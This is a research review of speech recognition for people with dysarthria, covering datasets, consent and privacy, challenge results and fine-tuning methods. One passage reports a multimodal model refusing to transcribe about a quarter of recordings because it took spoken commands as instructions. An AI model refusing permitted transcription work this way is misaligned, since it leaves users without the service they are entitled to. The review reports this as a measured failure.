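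Participants use a web tool to record themselves reading short phrases that someone might say in conversation, to a voice assistant or to a caregiver. Reading makes transcription much cheaper, because a transcriber only has to correct the prompt. But people pronounce words less precisely when they speak spontaneously, so a recognizer tested on read phrases may do worse in conversation. Google has collected some spontaneous speech from selected participants.

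Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, tested how much misread prompts matter. They chose nine speakers with Down syndrome, a group that made more reading errors than others. Correcting the training transcripts produced no significant improvement. Correcting the test transcripts lowered the measured WER for seven of the nine, by up to 4.5 percentage points. Accurate transcripts therefore seem to matter more for testing than for training, though all nine had only mild impairments.

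Automatic quality checks can also discard the speech that a project most needs. Jiang and colleagues ran a speech detector on 825,000 recordings, and it marked about 8,000 as containing no speech. When clinicians listened to 596 of these, they heard speech in 47.7%. Such errors affected a small share of the whole collection, but they were concentrated in certain groups, including people with Down syndrome, multiple sclerosis or a laryngectomy (surgical removal of the voice box). For 20 speakers from the most affected groups, this detector would have rejected about 4,000 of 32,000 recordings, while another would have rejected about 500, a difference of 175 recordings, or at least an hour of work, per person.

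Jiang and colleagues therefore did not use any such detector to select recordings. For the later expansion into other languages, however, Martin and colleagues describe automatic checks that could flag or exclude recordings, including those without speech. As evidence that the checks worked, they report that clinicians found few technical problems in the recordings that passed, but we can't tell from this how much usable speech the checks rejected.

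The expansion added 132 people: 76 Japanese speakers, 38 Spanish, 14 French and 4 Hindi. These groups are large enough to test the recording process in a new language, but too small to represent impaired speech in any of the four languages.

### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois runs SAP with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began in April 2023 with people with Parkinson's disease. In November 2023, it started recruiting people with ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or speech problems after a stroke. The target was 400 participants for each of the five conditions.

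A speech-language pathologist screens each SAP volunteer and then mentors them. LSVT Global, a speech therapy company, did this work for Parkinson's disease and recruited through more than 100 organizations, according to its *Celebrating Speech-Language-Hearing Month*. The mentors check that a person's speech is impaired, but SAP relies on participants to report their own diagnosis.

Participants record at home, on their own computer or phone. Mentors ask them not to perform for the microphone, because the aim is to train the computer on "your at-home voice". The recordings are therefore closer to everyday use than studio recordings would be, although the microphones and background noise vary.

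Each participant reads or repeats 350–400 phrases and answers 50–80 open questions. Most phrases are commands for a digital assistant, and the rest are sentences from novels. The project adapts the prompts to the participant. The standard set asks people to explain how to change a tire, while a set with simpler language asks them to explain how to send a text message. People who can't read the screen can repeat what a synthetic voice says, and those who are uncomfortable speaking freely can read single words instead of answering questions.

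*Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that 67% of the recordings in SAP's first release were commands, 22% were sentences from novels and 11% were spontaneous speech. The spontaneous recordings, which are answers to open questions, are longer than the others. In that release's test set, they were 11% of the recordings but about a third of the audio, so SAP can support tests of spontaneous speech much better than UA-Speech or TORGO can.

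At least one person listens to every recording before its release. Transcribers correct the prompt text to match what the participant said, and write out spontaneous answers word for word. They can mark a word as a guess. For the 2025 challenge, Zheng and colleagues removed these marks and treated the guesses as correct, so a recognizer could lose points when its output differed from a guess. This is most likely with severe dysarthria.

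Clinicians also rate a sample of each participant's read sentences on dozens of scales, such as intelligibility, breathiness and speaking rate. The plan was to rate 15 sentences from the first block of prompts and 15 from the last, which could reveal changes in the person's speech during participation. SAP now promises ratings for 15 recordings per person in its *FAQ on using our data*.

| SAP data | Participants | Hours | Conditions |
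|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, with its test set | 253 | about 215 | Parkinson's disease |
| April 2024, used in the 2025 challenge | 524 | about 415 | Five, mostly Parkinson's disease |
| Package offered in 2026 | about 1,130 | 1,090 | Five |

The last row comes from the Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project*, which also states that about 65 organizations use the data. To get access, an organization signs a data use agreement and submits a one-page proposal. Users agree to protect the recordings from theft and not to try to identify participants. They may use the data to develop commercial products but can't pass it on to anyone who hasn't signed the agreement.

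### Mostly Parkinson's disease, mostly mild

In the 2025 challenge, people with Parkinson's disease supplied 73.4% of the training speech and 75.9% of the test speech. This was a result of timing, since participants made most of the recordings before SAP opened to other conditions. But it affects both what a recognizer learns and how developers judge it. If $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of the words in a test, the overall error rate is

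$$\text{WER}=\sum_g \pi_g\,\text{WER}_g$$

If each group's share of the test speech is used as an approximate weight, a 10-point improvement for everyone with Parkinson's disease lowers the overall WER by about 7.6 points, while the same improvement for everyone else lowers it by about 2.4. Training also gives more weight to groups with more recordings, because it usually adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over all the training recordings.

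Recordings of people with Parkinson's disease give a recognizer few examples of some distortions found in the speech of people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. In Down syndrome, for instance, the shape of the tongue and jaw also affects speech, and errors can be inconsistent.

Still, a group with little training data doesn't necessarily benefit less. The best systems in the challenge reduced errors proportionally more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's disease. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. The test was too small to show whether people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome benefited as much.

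The imbalance between conditions has since become smaller. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) break down the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) recordings they hold by diagnosis: 420 people with Parkinson's disease, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who have had a stroke. The organizers of the project's second challenge call its data "etiology-balanced", meaning balanced by diagnosis. That term would overstate the balance in the *CANDOR* breakdown, which has more than four people with Parkinson's disease for each one who has had a stroke.

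Severity may be harder to balance. Most of the rated recordings in the first release had normal intelligibility, and 14% had a mild impairment. Only 1.5% were rated severe, which is about 80 recordings, or roughly three participants' worth of rated recordings. Jia and colleagues reported that intelligibility ratings in a later release with all five conditions were still "heavily biased toward level 1", the mildest level.

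If severe speech made up 1.5% of the words in a test, halving its WER from 80% to 40% would lower the overall WER by only 0.6 percentage points. A developer who compares models by their average WER could easily overlook this. Muller and colleagues also found severity ratings for only 188 of the 1,236 SAP participants in their collection, so researchers can't use ratings to select everyone with severe dysarthria.

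SAP accepts only adults, so it has no recordings of children. *My Voice Library* (2026) describes a plan to record Australians aged 8 to 18 with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, using words and sentences presented as a game.

### CANDOR and languages other than English

CANDOR brings together 61 existing collections in 17 languages. It includes 2,057 speakers with dysarthria, who supply 1,179 hours of its audio, and 19,538 typical speakers. Muller and colleagues put the collections, which others had recorded, into a common format and documented where each one came from.

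SAP accounts for 1,236 of the speakers with dysarthria. Of the remaining 821, 732 speak languages other than English. The largest groups speak Italian (140), Dutch (133), Spanish (106), Slovak (95) and Mandarin (75). The table shows that the conditions are unevenly represented. Its total is 2,055 rather than 2,057 because Muller and colleagues took the diagnoses from a slightly different set of records.

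| Condition | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 445 | 250 | 695 |
| Cerebral palsy | 286 | 167 | 453 |
| ALS | 321 | 94 | 415 |
| Down syndrome | 165 | 1 | 166 |
| Stroke | 102 | 9 | 111 |
| Mixed or other | 3 | 212 | 215 |

In CANDOR, cerebral palsy is the best condition for comparing languages because its speakers use seven, including four African languages. All but one of the speakers with Parkinson's disease use European languages. Almost all of the Down syndrome data comes from SAP.

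For each collection, Muller and colleagues record the license, the signed agreement or other permission, the institution responsible, and the countries through which the data passed. In doing so, they found that three speaker codes in UGAkan, a collection of impaired speech in the Ghanaian language Akan, almost entirely duplicated other speakers' recordings, and they reduced the count from 41 speakers to 38. Without such a check, the same recordings could appear in both training and testing under different speaker codes.

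The total of 2,057 people may also include some who have a diagnosis but no speech impairment. One Italian collection has 102 people with ALS, but only 81 of them have dysarthria by its own measure, and CANDOR counts only those 81. Most collections don't publish the scores needed for this check.

CANDOR's typical speakers are poor controls for measuring a disparity. Most come from collections of audiobooks, parliamentary speeches and other reading, while the speakers with dysarthria may have recorded commands, single words or only long vowels. The groups also aren't matched for age, sex or recording conditions. Severity is also hard to compare across collections, because the 15 that label it use different scales with no validated conversion between them.

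A large dataset doesn't guarantee useful tests. Muller and colleagues trained recognizers for six languages other than English, but only Mandarin had enough real dysarthric speech outside the training data for a usable result. The character error rate was 33.7%, but with only seven speakers in the test, the 95% confidence interval ran from 17% to 60%. For Hungarian, Italian and Dutch, the researchers had used all the real dysarthric speech for training.

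Recording impaired speech in low-resource languages may need different methods. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) reports on recordings made in Ghana using 1,000 pictures for people to describe and 1,000 written prompts. Participants who couldn't read Akan could listen to the prompts and repeat them. Speech therapists helped choose participants from towns and rural areas.

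### What recording asks of people

Speaking for hours tires many people with dysarthria, and fatigue can change their speech. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment notice for people who have had a stroke, describes a task of 600 recordings that takes about seven hours, spread over up to three months. Project Euphonia cut its request from 1,500 phrases to 300 after finding that about 20 minutes of speech could be enough to personalize a recognizer. It also removed phrases that were hard to pronounce or put too much emphasis on physical mobility.

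The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) pays participants up to $180 and a caregiver who helps up to $90, in Amazon gift codes. A participant who finishes in seven hours earns about $26 an hour, but someone who speaks half as fast might need 14 hours and earn about $13 an hour. According to SAP's *Frequently asked questions*, it pays the participant in three installments of $60, after 200, 400 and 600 recordings, so a person who has to stop after 190 would receive nothing. Smaller, more frequent payments would be fairer to people who tire quickly, and might bring in recordings of more severely impaired speech.

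People have other reasons besides pay to take part. In the Speech Accessibility Project's *Participant Q&A* (2025), residents of a care center mostly talk about wanting speech recognition to work better for themselves and others.

Privacy is harder to protect in voice recordings than in written answers, because a voice can identify a person even without a name. Muller and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,800 people with speech or voice disorders in which automatic speaker verification had an error rate of 0.89%. Dysarthria didn't make people noticeably easier to identify than typical speakers. The risk depends more on how many people an attacker has to search through.

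Muller and colleagues tested this on three collections that each contain recordings of a single person. When they searched among about 2,300 speakers, at most 14% of the apparent matches were correct for two of the people, but 82% were correct for the third. An attacker who already knows the country, diagnosis and clinic may have only one candidate left. The researchers therefore published only the language and the broad type of condition for single-person collections.

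SAP withholds each participant's age, gender, race and region for the same reason and gives only totals. This protects people with rare combinations of characteristics but prevents researchers from checking whether a recognizer works worse for, say, older women with ALS. State privacy laws also limit recruitment. The project's sign-up page excludes residents of Illinois, where the project is based, and of Texas and Washington.

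People who agree to be recorded may still object to some later uses of their recordings. SAP participants can withdraw, and the project then tells everyone who has the data to remove their recordings from future work. A model trained before the withdrawal would presumably retain what it had learned from them. Under the consent form of HeardAI, another project that collects speech samples, participants cannot withdraw once they have submitted their recordings. This rule is stricter, but it reflects how hard it is to remove one voice from a finished dataset or model.

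A license can allow more than the participants agreed to. UGAkan has an open license, but Muller and colleagues found that its consent form only permits using the recordings to train speech recognizers. They hold individual consent records for few of the collections in CANDOR. For two small sets of clips from television documentaries about ALS, they have no agreement with the broadcasters or the speakers.

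### Who can build on the recordings

UA-Speech's license forbids commercial use. Its creators, like those of some other collections, wanted to protect participants and assumed that most misuse would be commercial. But this also keeps the data from companies that want to build better products for people with dysarthria. Project Euphonia's original consent form didn't allow Google to share the recordings, so outside researchers can't train on the full collection or check results based on it. Euphonia participants can choose to give their recordings to SAP as well.

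SAP's agreement is a reasonable compromise because it permits commercial use without making the recordings public, but access is still unequal. Speech Accessibility Project (2025) explains that the companies funding the project receive the data first. Others have to apply, and approval for the second challenge typically took two to four weeks. A university can manage this easily, but an independent programmer who wants to build a tool for a relative may have no institution to sign the agreement.

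In CANDOR, open licenses cover 9 of the 31 collections that contain dysarthric speech, but only 10.5% of the speakers and 8.2% of the hours. The last two shares are low mostly because of the terms of one very large collection, SAP. Without it, they rise to 26.2% and 31.2%. Researchers cannot get CANDOR as a single download and have to request the restricted recordings from each institution. Muller and colleagues had not yet released their catalog or code when they published the paper.

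Sharing trained models avoids some of these restrictions. Muller and colleagues write that SAP's agreement lets users publish and sell a model trained on the recordings if it contains no more than a minimal portion of them. Developers need to check that a model meets this condition, because models can memorize and reproduce parts of their training data.

Another option is federated learning, which keeps the recordings on each speaker's device. The device trains a copy of the model on that person's speech and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Zhong and colleagues simulated this with UA-Speech, treating each of the 16 speakers as a separate device. The table compares their best federated system with one trained on everyone's recordings in one place. Both systems adapt part of the model to the speaker.

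| Intelligibility | WER, recordings in one place | WER, federated |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 59.5% | 69.0% |
| Low | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| Mid | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| High | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All speakers | 27.7% | 30.4% |

Keeping the recordings private did not reduce accuracy for people with fairly clear speech, but it raised the WER by almost 10 points for those with very low intelligibility. For now, this kind of privacy would reduce accuracy most for the people whose speech is already recognized least accurately. The results are for single words from 16 people, and better ways of combining the models could narrow the gap.

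## Training shared recognizers on impaired speech

A shared recognizer is a single model that serves many people, including people whose recordings were not in its training data. Developers fine-tune it on speech from hundreds of impaired speakers, hoping it will learn distortions that many of them share, such as weak consonants or a slow rhythm, and recognize the speech of new speakers who have them.

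Training on even one hour of such speech reduces errors substantially. Ducorroy and Riad (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on SAP recordings in *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, and tested it on a selection of development recordings that included all the longest ones. The WER was 33.7% without fine-tuning, 21.2% after training on one hour, 18.5% on ten hours and 15.0% on 289 hours. The first hour accounted for two thirds of the improvement from 289 hours, though part of that early gain probably came from learning the conventions of SAP's transcripts, which takes few examples.

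### The 2025 challenge

The main public comparison of such recognizers is the 2025 SAP challenge, which Zheng and colleagues organized. Teams received 290 hours of recordings from 369 people for training and 44 hours from another 55 people for development. They submitted their models to a private server that held recordings of 100 more people, split into Test1 and Test2. Test1 scores appeared on a public leaderboard during the competition, while Test2 scores stayed hidden until the end and decided the ranking.

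Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries. The baseline, Whisper large-v2 without fine-tuning, had a WER of 17.82% on Test2. The winner's WER was 8.11%, or 54% lower. Only 12 teams beat the baseline's WER, although 17 beat its semantic score, so access to the training data did not guarantee a better recognizer.

| Place | Starting model | Main additions to fine-tuning | WER on Test2 |
|---|---|---|---|
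| 1 | Parakeet-TDT 1.1B | Cutting recordings into sentences, averaging checkpoints | 8.11% |
| 2 | Whisper large-v3 | Cutting recordings at pauses, self-training | 10.03% |
| 3 | Whisper large-v2 | Removing invented text, filtering the training data | 10.51% |
| 4 | Whisper large-v3 | Correction by a language model | 10.90% |
| 5 | Parakeet-RNNT 0.6B | Comparing several model designs | 11.62% |
| Baseline | Whisper large-v2 | No fine-tuning | 17.82% |

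The second, third and fourth teams are within 0.9 points of each other. Test2 has only 50 people, so the order of these three teams could easily change with another group of speakers, though the winner's lead is more convincing.

A model's score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of its score afterward. Without fine-tuning, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.81% on Test2, worse than large-v2, yet the second- and fourth-placed teams built on it.

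### The winner's three steps

*Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. Researchers had often started from self-supervised models, which learn from audio without transcripts. Takahashi and colleagues expected better results from a model that was already a very accurate recognizer, so they chose NVIDIA's Parakeet-TDT. Its decoder predicts each piece of text and its duration.

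In the second step, the team cut long recordings into sentences by forced alignment. An aligner uses the known transcript to estimate when the speaker said each word, and so where each sentence starts and ends. The team could then train on recordings that would otherwise have been too long.

The third step was to average the weights of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If $\theta_k$ contains all the weights of copy $k$, the final model has the weights

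$$\bar{\theta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\theta_k$$

This works because all the copies come from the same pretrained model, so each weight has much the same role in every copy. The result is a single model that runs as fast as any one of the copies.

Ducorroy and Riad measured the effect of averaging in their entry. They compared one fine-tuned Whisper model with an average of 30 checkpoints from one training run and with an average of models from 30 separate runs.

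| Length of recording | One model | 30 checkpoints, one run | 30 separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 seconds | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 5–30 seconds | 13.1% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Over 30 seconds | 30.8% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| All | 15.0% | 13.9% | 13.2% |

Averaging helped most on long recordings. It also helped on new speakers and new sentences, lowering the WER on Test1 from 14.5% to 11.2%. But a refined version still had a WER of about 12.4% on Test2, well above the winner's, so averaging can't be the main reason the winner did better.

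Whisper and Parakeet also handle long recordings differently, which may explain more of the gap between them. Whisper accepts at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, while Parakeet's encoder can process hours in one pass. *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second, which used a fine-tuned Whisper large-v3. In the team's own test, the fine-tuned model had a WER of 13.3%, and just cutting long recordings into equal parts before transcription lowered it to 7.6%. People who speak slowly or block often need more time for the same sentence, so a limit on length affects them more.

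### How the other leading systems differed

Wang and colleagues also wanted to train on long recordings but had no transcripts for the separate parts, so they used their model to transcribe them. If the joined transcript matched the correct one exactly, the parts and their text went into the training data. If it had the right number of words but some were wrong, the researchers replaced those with the corresponding words from the correct transcript. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. Three rounds lowered the WER on Test2 from 11.2% to 10.4%, and adding the development recordings to the training data lowered it to 10.0%. A fourth round raised the WER.

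The third and fourth teams used forms of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 32,000. The third team used AdaLoRA, which gives larger matrices to the parts of the model that benefit most.

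*Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined AdaLoRA with a speaker vector, a list of numbers that summarizes how a voice sounds. Giving this vector to Whisper's decoder lowered the WER on the development set from 11.7% to 8.1%, and the same model had a WER of 10.7% on Test1.

Such drops in accuracy from a team's own test to the hidden tests were common. Gohider and Basir fine-tuned Parakeet-RNNT in *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR*. La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper and added a language model in *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*.

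| System | WER on the team's own test | WER on Test2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three rounds | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| La Quatra and colleagues | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| Gohider and Basir | 4.9% | 11.8% |

Test2 was also harder than the development set for unadapted recognizers. La Quatra and colleagues found that the WER of Whisper large-v3 without fine-tuning rose by 2.9 points, from 11.6% on the development set to 14.5% on Test2. The WER of their best system rose by 6.5 points. The larger increase is most likely because the development set contains sentences familiar from training, while the hidden tests do not.

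A later study, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, supports this explanation. Its fine-tuned Parakeet model got 2.6% of characters wrong when new speakers said sentences from the training data and 6.4% when they said new sentences. Before fine-tuning, the model had done worse on the training sentences (16.2% against 9.9%), so they weren't simply easier. Some of the gap came from the length of the recordings, but after matching for length the error rates were still 4.9% and 8.3%.

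### Parkinson's disease and ALS

The baseline recognizer did about equally well for people with Parkinson's disease and people with ALS, but the five best systems did better for one group than the other, according to Zheng and colleagues.

| Condition | Baseline WER | Average of the top five | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 17.1% | 10.1% | 41% |
| ALS | 16.9% | 7.4% | 56% |

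Fine-tuning created a 2.7-point gap that disadvantaged the group that had supplied most of the training data. A few people with very high error rates probably account for much of the gap. For the winning system, the standard deviation between speakers was 14.0 points for people with Parkinson's disease and 3.3 points for people with ALS. The corpus also includes seven people who produced extremely long runs of stuttering, and others who spoke extremely fast or slowly.

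Test2 had too few people with the other three conditions because Zheng and colleagues chose its speakers at random, regardless of diagnosis, and few participants had these conditions. In the training data that Ducorroy and Riad describe, 23 of 368 people had cerebral palsy, 29 had Down syndrome and 11 had had a stroke. At those rates, a random group of 50 would include about three people with cerebral palsy, four with Down syndrome and one or two who had had a stroke, so a single unusual speaker could decide the result for a condition.

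### The second challenge

The second challenge has more people from these groups. The Speech Accessibility Project announced that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted the challenge as one of 16 competitions for 2026. The training data covers 875 people: 311 with Parkinson's disease, 167 with ALS, 167 with cerebral palsy, 145 with Down syndrome and 85 who have had a stroke. People with Parkinson's disease make up 36% of the training speakers, down from 66% in the first challenge.

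One track ranks recognizers by accuracy alone, now measured mainly by character error rate (CER). The other also measures delay, which the Speech Accessibility Project calculates by averaging two medians, the time until the first text appears and the time from the end of the audio to the final text. Teams whose systems no other system beats on both accuracy and delay will share a $10,000 prize equally.

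As of November 2026, the organizers had not released the Test2 results that decide the prizes. On Test1, the official baseline had a CER of 15.26%, and the best entry in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* had 7.81%. That entry used the same kind of Parakeet model and the same weight-averaging technique as the 2025 winner.

The same team's entries in the delay-sensitive track were almost as accurate, with a CER of about 8.0%, and ran without a graphics card. The first version took 7.4 seconds to show a word that stayed on the screen. Later versions took 0.4 seconds and finished the text about half a second after the recording ended. This is fast enough for dictation or commands, but the test measures delay from the known end of a recording, so it doesn't show whether a recognizer can tell a long pause from the end of a sentence.

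The official baseline is also fairly weak, which makes the entries look better. It had a WER of 21.53% on Test1, while another Parakeet model had 17.45% without fine-tuning, according to dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*. The team's best entry had a WER of 11.69%, which is 46% lower than the baseline's but only 33% lower than the untuned model's.

The first version of dys-asr's own model shows how fine-tuning can go wrong. SAP's transcripts of spontaneous answers include the interview question in square brackets, although the speaker didn't read it aloud. dys-asr trained on these transcripts unchanged, and the model learned to output questions that weren't spoken in the recordings. Its WER on Test1 was 32.08%, almost twice that of the model it started from. For the next version, dys-asr removed the bracketed text and all recordings over 30 seconds. The WER on the development set fell from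 22.3% to 11.5%, very likely because of the corrected transcripts.

The two fine-tuned models allow a first comparison across all five conditions.

| Condition | CER before fine-tuning | CER after | Mean WER of dys-asr's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7.5% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| ALS | 8.6% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Down syndrome | 14.7% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Cerebral palsy | 20.4% | 8.5% | 20.4% |
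| Stroke | 20.6% | 8.6% | 14.8% |

The character error rates come from 41 people and the word error rates from 124. Only four of the 41 had had a stroke. Fine-tuning removed more than half of the errors for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy and stroke, compared with about 40% for the other two conditions. Even after fine-tuning, people with Down syndrome or cerebral palsy had almost three times the word error rate of people with Parkinson's disease. All these rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use, because most of the development recordings contain sentences that also occur in the training data.

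### Synthetic speech and voice conversion

Synthetic speech can provide training sentences that no impaired speaker had to record, but whether it helps depends largely on the synthesizer. Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned the synthesizer Parler-TTS on SAP recordings and used language models to write new sentences in the style of SAP's prompts. Adding an equal amount of this synthetic speech to the real recordings lowered the WER on the development set from 8.05% to 7.47%. A second synthesizer, OpenVoice, imitated a speaker's style from one recording without training on dysarthric speech. Adding the same amount of its output raised the WER to 9.14%.

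The first synthesizer helped people with ALS most, lowering their WER from 6.5% to 4.9%. For people with Down syndrome, WER fell only from 23.0% to 22.1%. The team finished its best models after the challenge had closed and has no hidden-test scores for them. Other systems lost enough accuracy on the hidden tests that an overall gain of 0.6 points might disappear there.

Voice cloning, a newer method, needs only a few seconds of speech from each person. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria, using one sentence of about seven seconds from each. They generated 15 hours of training speech from audiobook text and fine-tuned Whisper-medium on real recordings, cloned speech or both.

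| Severity (speakers) | No fine-tuning | Real | Cloned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (1) | 82.3% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Moderate to severe (3) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 23.8% | 27.0% | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| Mild (3) | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Overall | 31.6% | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.1% |

Cloned speech did almost as well as real recordings, though cloning used only seven seconds of audio per person. Increasing the cloned speech to 50 hours raised the overall WER to 28.4%, perhaps because the model learned the quirks of the synthesizer. For the one speaker with moderate dysarthria, every kind of fine-tuning increased the errors. These results apply only to the people whose voices the researchers cloned.

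A test on 58 SAP speakers is more relevant to new users. Training on TORGO's real recordings hardly changed the WER (14.5% before, 14.4% after), while training on cloned speech lowered it to 12.8% overall and from 54.7% to 41.6% for people with cerebral palsy. Some of this improvement may have come from the text rather than the cloned voices, because the test used only sentences from novels and the cloned speech used similar text from audiobooks. Training on typical voices reading the same text would have separated the two effects.

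Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words and, ideally, the pronunciation. In *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used it to train a synthesizer that takes a voice and a pattern of dysarthria as separate inputs, so it can combine one person's dysarthria with the voices of many typical speakers.

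In each run, the researchers left one TORGO speaker out of training and tested on that person. For the four speakers they class as severe, adding as much synthetic as real speech lowered the average WER from 40.9% to 22.2%, or to 26.9% when they trained the synthesizer without voice conversion. The drop to 22.2% is the largest gain from synthetic speech in any of these studies, but TORGO's speakers share prompts, so some of the gain may again come from test sentences that were also in the training data.

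Synthetic speech is a poor replacement for real recordings when a synthesizer has to capture one person's speech. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), a study of a single Hungarian speaker, combined about 10 hours of synthetic speech with 21 minutes of real speech. Leaving out the real speech always made the results worse.

### Correcting transcripts with a language model

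A recognizer usually considers several possible transcripts, and the right one may be among those it rejects. La Quatra and colleagues had Whisper produce 20 candidates for each recording, chose five that differed clearly from one another, and trained a language model to write the correct sentence from them. In one example, Whisper's first choice was "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday." The second candidate, with "pet" and "sits on my lap", was correct, and the language model chose it.

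This correction lowered the WER of a fine-tuned Whisper from 7.17% to 6.40% on the development set, but only from 13.04% to 12.89% on Test2, or about one fewer error per 670 words. The language model had been trained on SAP's sentences, so it was probably much better at restoring familiar prompts than at correcting new ones.

Correction did not help with single words, which had a WER of 63% with and without it. The recognizer tended to turn them into phrases, such as "Lonnie Hill" for "Birmingham". The fourth-placed team in the challenge also used a language model for correction, so systems that use the method can do well. But there is only weak evidence that correction helps much with new sentences.

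### Clinical information in the prompt

Multimodal language models also accept written instructions, so a clinic could tell one that the speaker has ALS, speaks slowly and has a breathy voice. This description might help a human listener. Moure and colleagues tested whether it helped ten of these models, using SAP recordings with clinicians' ratings.

For four of the models, WER changed by less than one percentage point. Five did worse. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma 4 that reasons before it answers, had a WER about 20 points higher with clinical information. Another Gemma model refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4%, often because it treated a spoken command as an instruction and replied that it couldn't help. The tenth model, Audio Flamingo 3, improved to a WER of about 16%, but only because the prompt stopped it from describing the audio.

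The researchers then replaced the clinical information given to two models with a different speaker's profile, random text or general instructions about transcription, all of similar length. The wrong profile had about the same effect as the right one, and random text was almost as harmful. General instructions did the least harm. The models evidently reacted to the presence of extra text that wasn't an instruction rather than to what it said about the speaker.

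Fine-tuning removed the harm. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral-Small with LoRA on audio alone, which produced the drop in WER on new speakers described earlier, from 13.9% to 6.7%. A version also trained with clinical profiles reached 6.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on impaired speech. Giving the profile-trained version another speaker's profile made no meaningful difference either. A smaller Gemma model's WER was about 0.4 points lower with the right profile than with the wrong one.

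Moure and colleagues argue that the profiles are still useful for the hardest recordings. On recordings where the audio-only version of Voxtral got more than 40% of the words wrong, the version with profiles had a WER 11.7 points lower. Using profiles only for difficult recordings would lower the overall WER from 6.65% to 5.99%. However, this requires knowing which recordings the audio-only version will get wrong, and they found no practical way to predict that.

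This argument also has a statistical problem. If two recognizers are equally accurate but make different mistakes, using the second only where the first did badly will lower the combined error rate, even if the second has no special skill with difficult speech. Since right and wrong profiles gave equivalent results on Voxtral, switching to a version with wrong profiles might work just as well. Until someone runs that comparison, the gain on hard recordings is not good evidence that the model uses clinical information.

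### Accuracy on typical speech

Training a recognizer only on impaired speech could make it less accurate for everyone else, because the training doesn't penalize errors on typical speech. Neither SAP challenge tests for this, so their rankings don't show whether the best systems would also work for typical speakers.

Google's research suggests that a shared model can serve people with and without speech impairments if it is trained on speech from both groups. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added about 1,000 hours of impaired speech to the data used to fine-tune a large recognizer. This was less than 1% of the recognizer's training data. Accuracy improved by 33% on read phrases and 26% on spontaneous conversation, with no significant decline on standard tests of typical speech. The added data also closed 64% of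 the gap between the original recognizer and ones personalized to each speaker.

The proportions of impaired and typical speech matter when the training set is small. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model to recognize speech using a mixture of 30% impaired recordings from Project Euphonia and 70% typical speech from LibriSpeech. The model improved on impaired speech and lost little accuracy on typical speech. Models trained on only one of the two sources did extremely poorly on the other. The language model had not been trained to recognize speech before, so an established recognizer would probably lose less accuracy on typical speech, but including typical recordings is a simple precaution. A company could then improve its standard product without requiring users to disclose a disability or find a special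 setting.

### Gains for people with severe impairments

*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* found that fine-tuning Parakeet removed the largest share of errors for the people who are hardest to understand. The researchers grouped 124 new speakers by how many characters an unadapted Whisper got wrong, then measured Parakeet's errors on new sentences before and after fine-tuning.

| Whisper's CER | Speakers | Parakeet before | Parakeet after | Errors removed |
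|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

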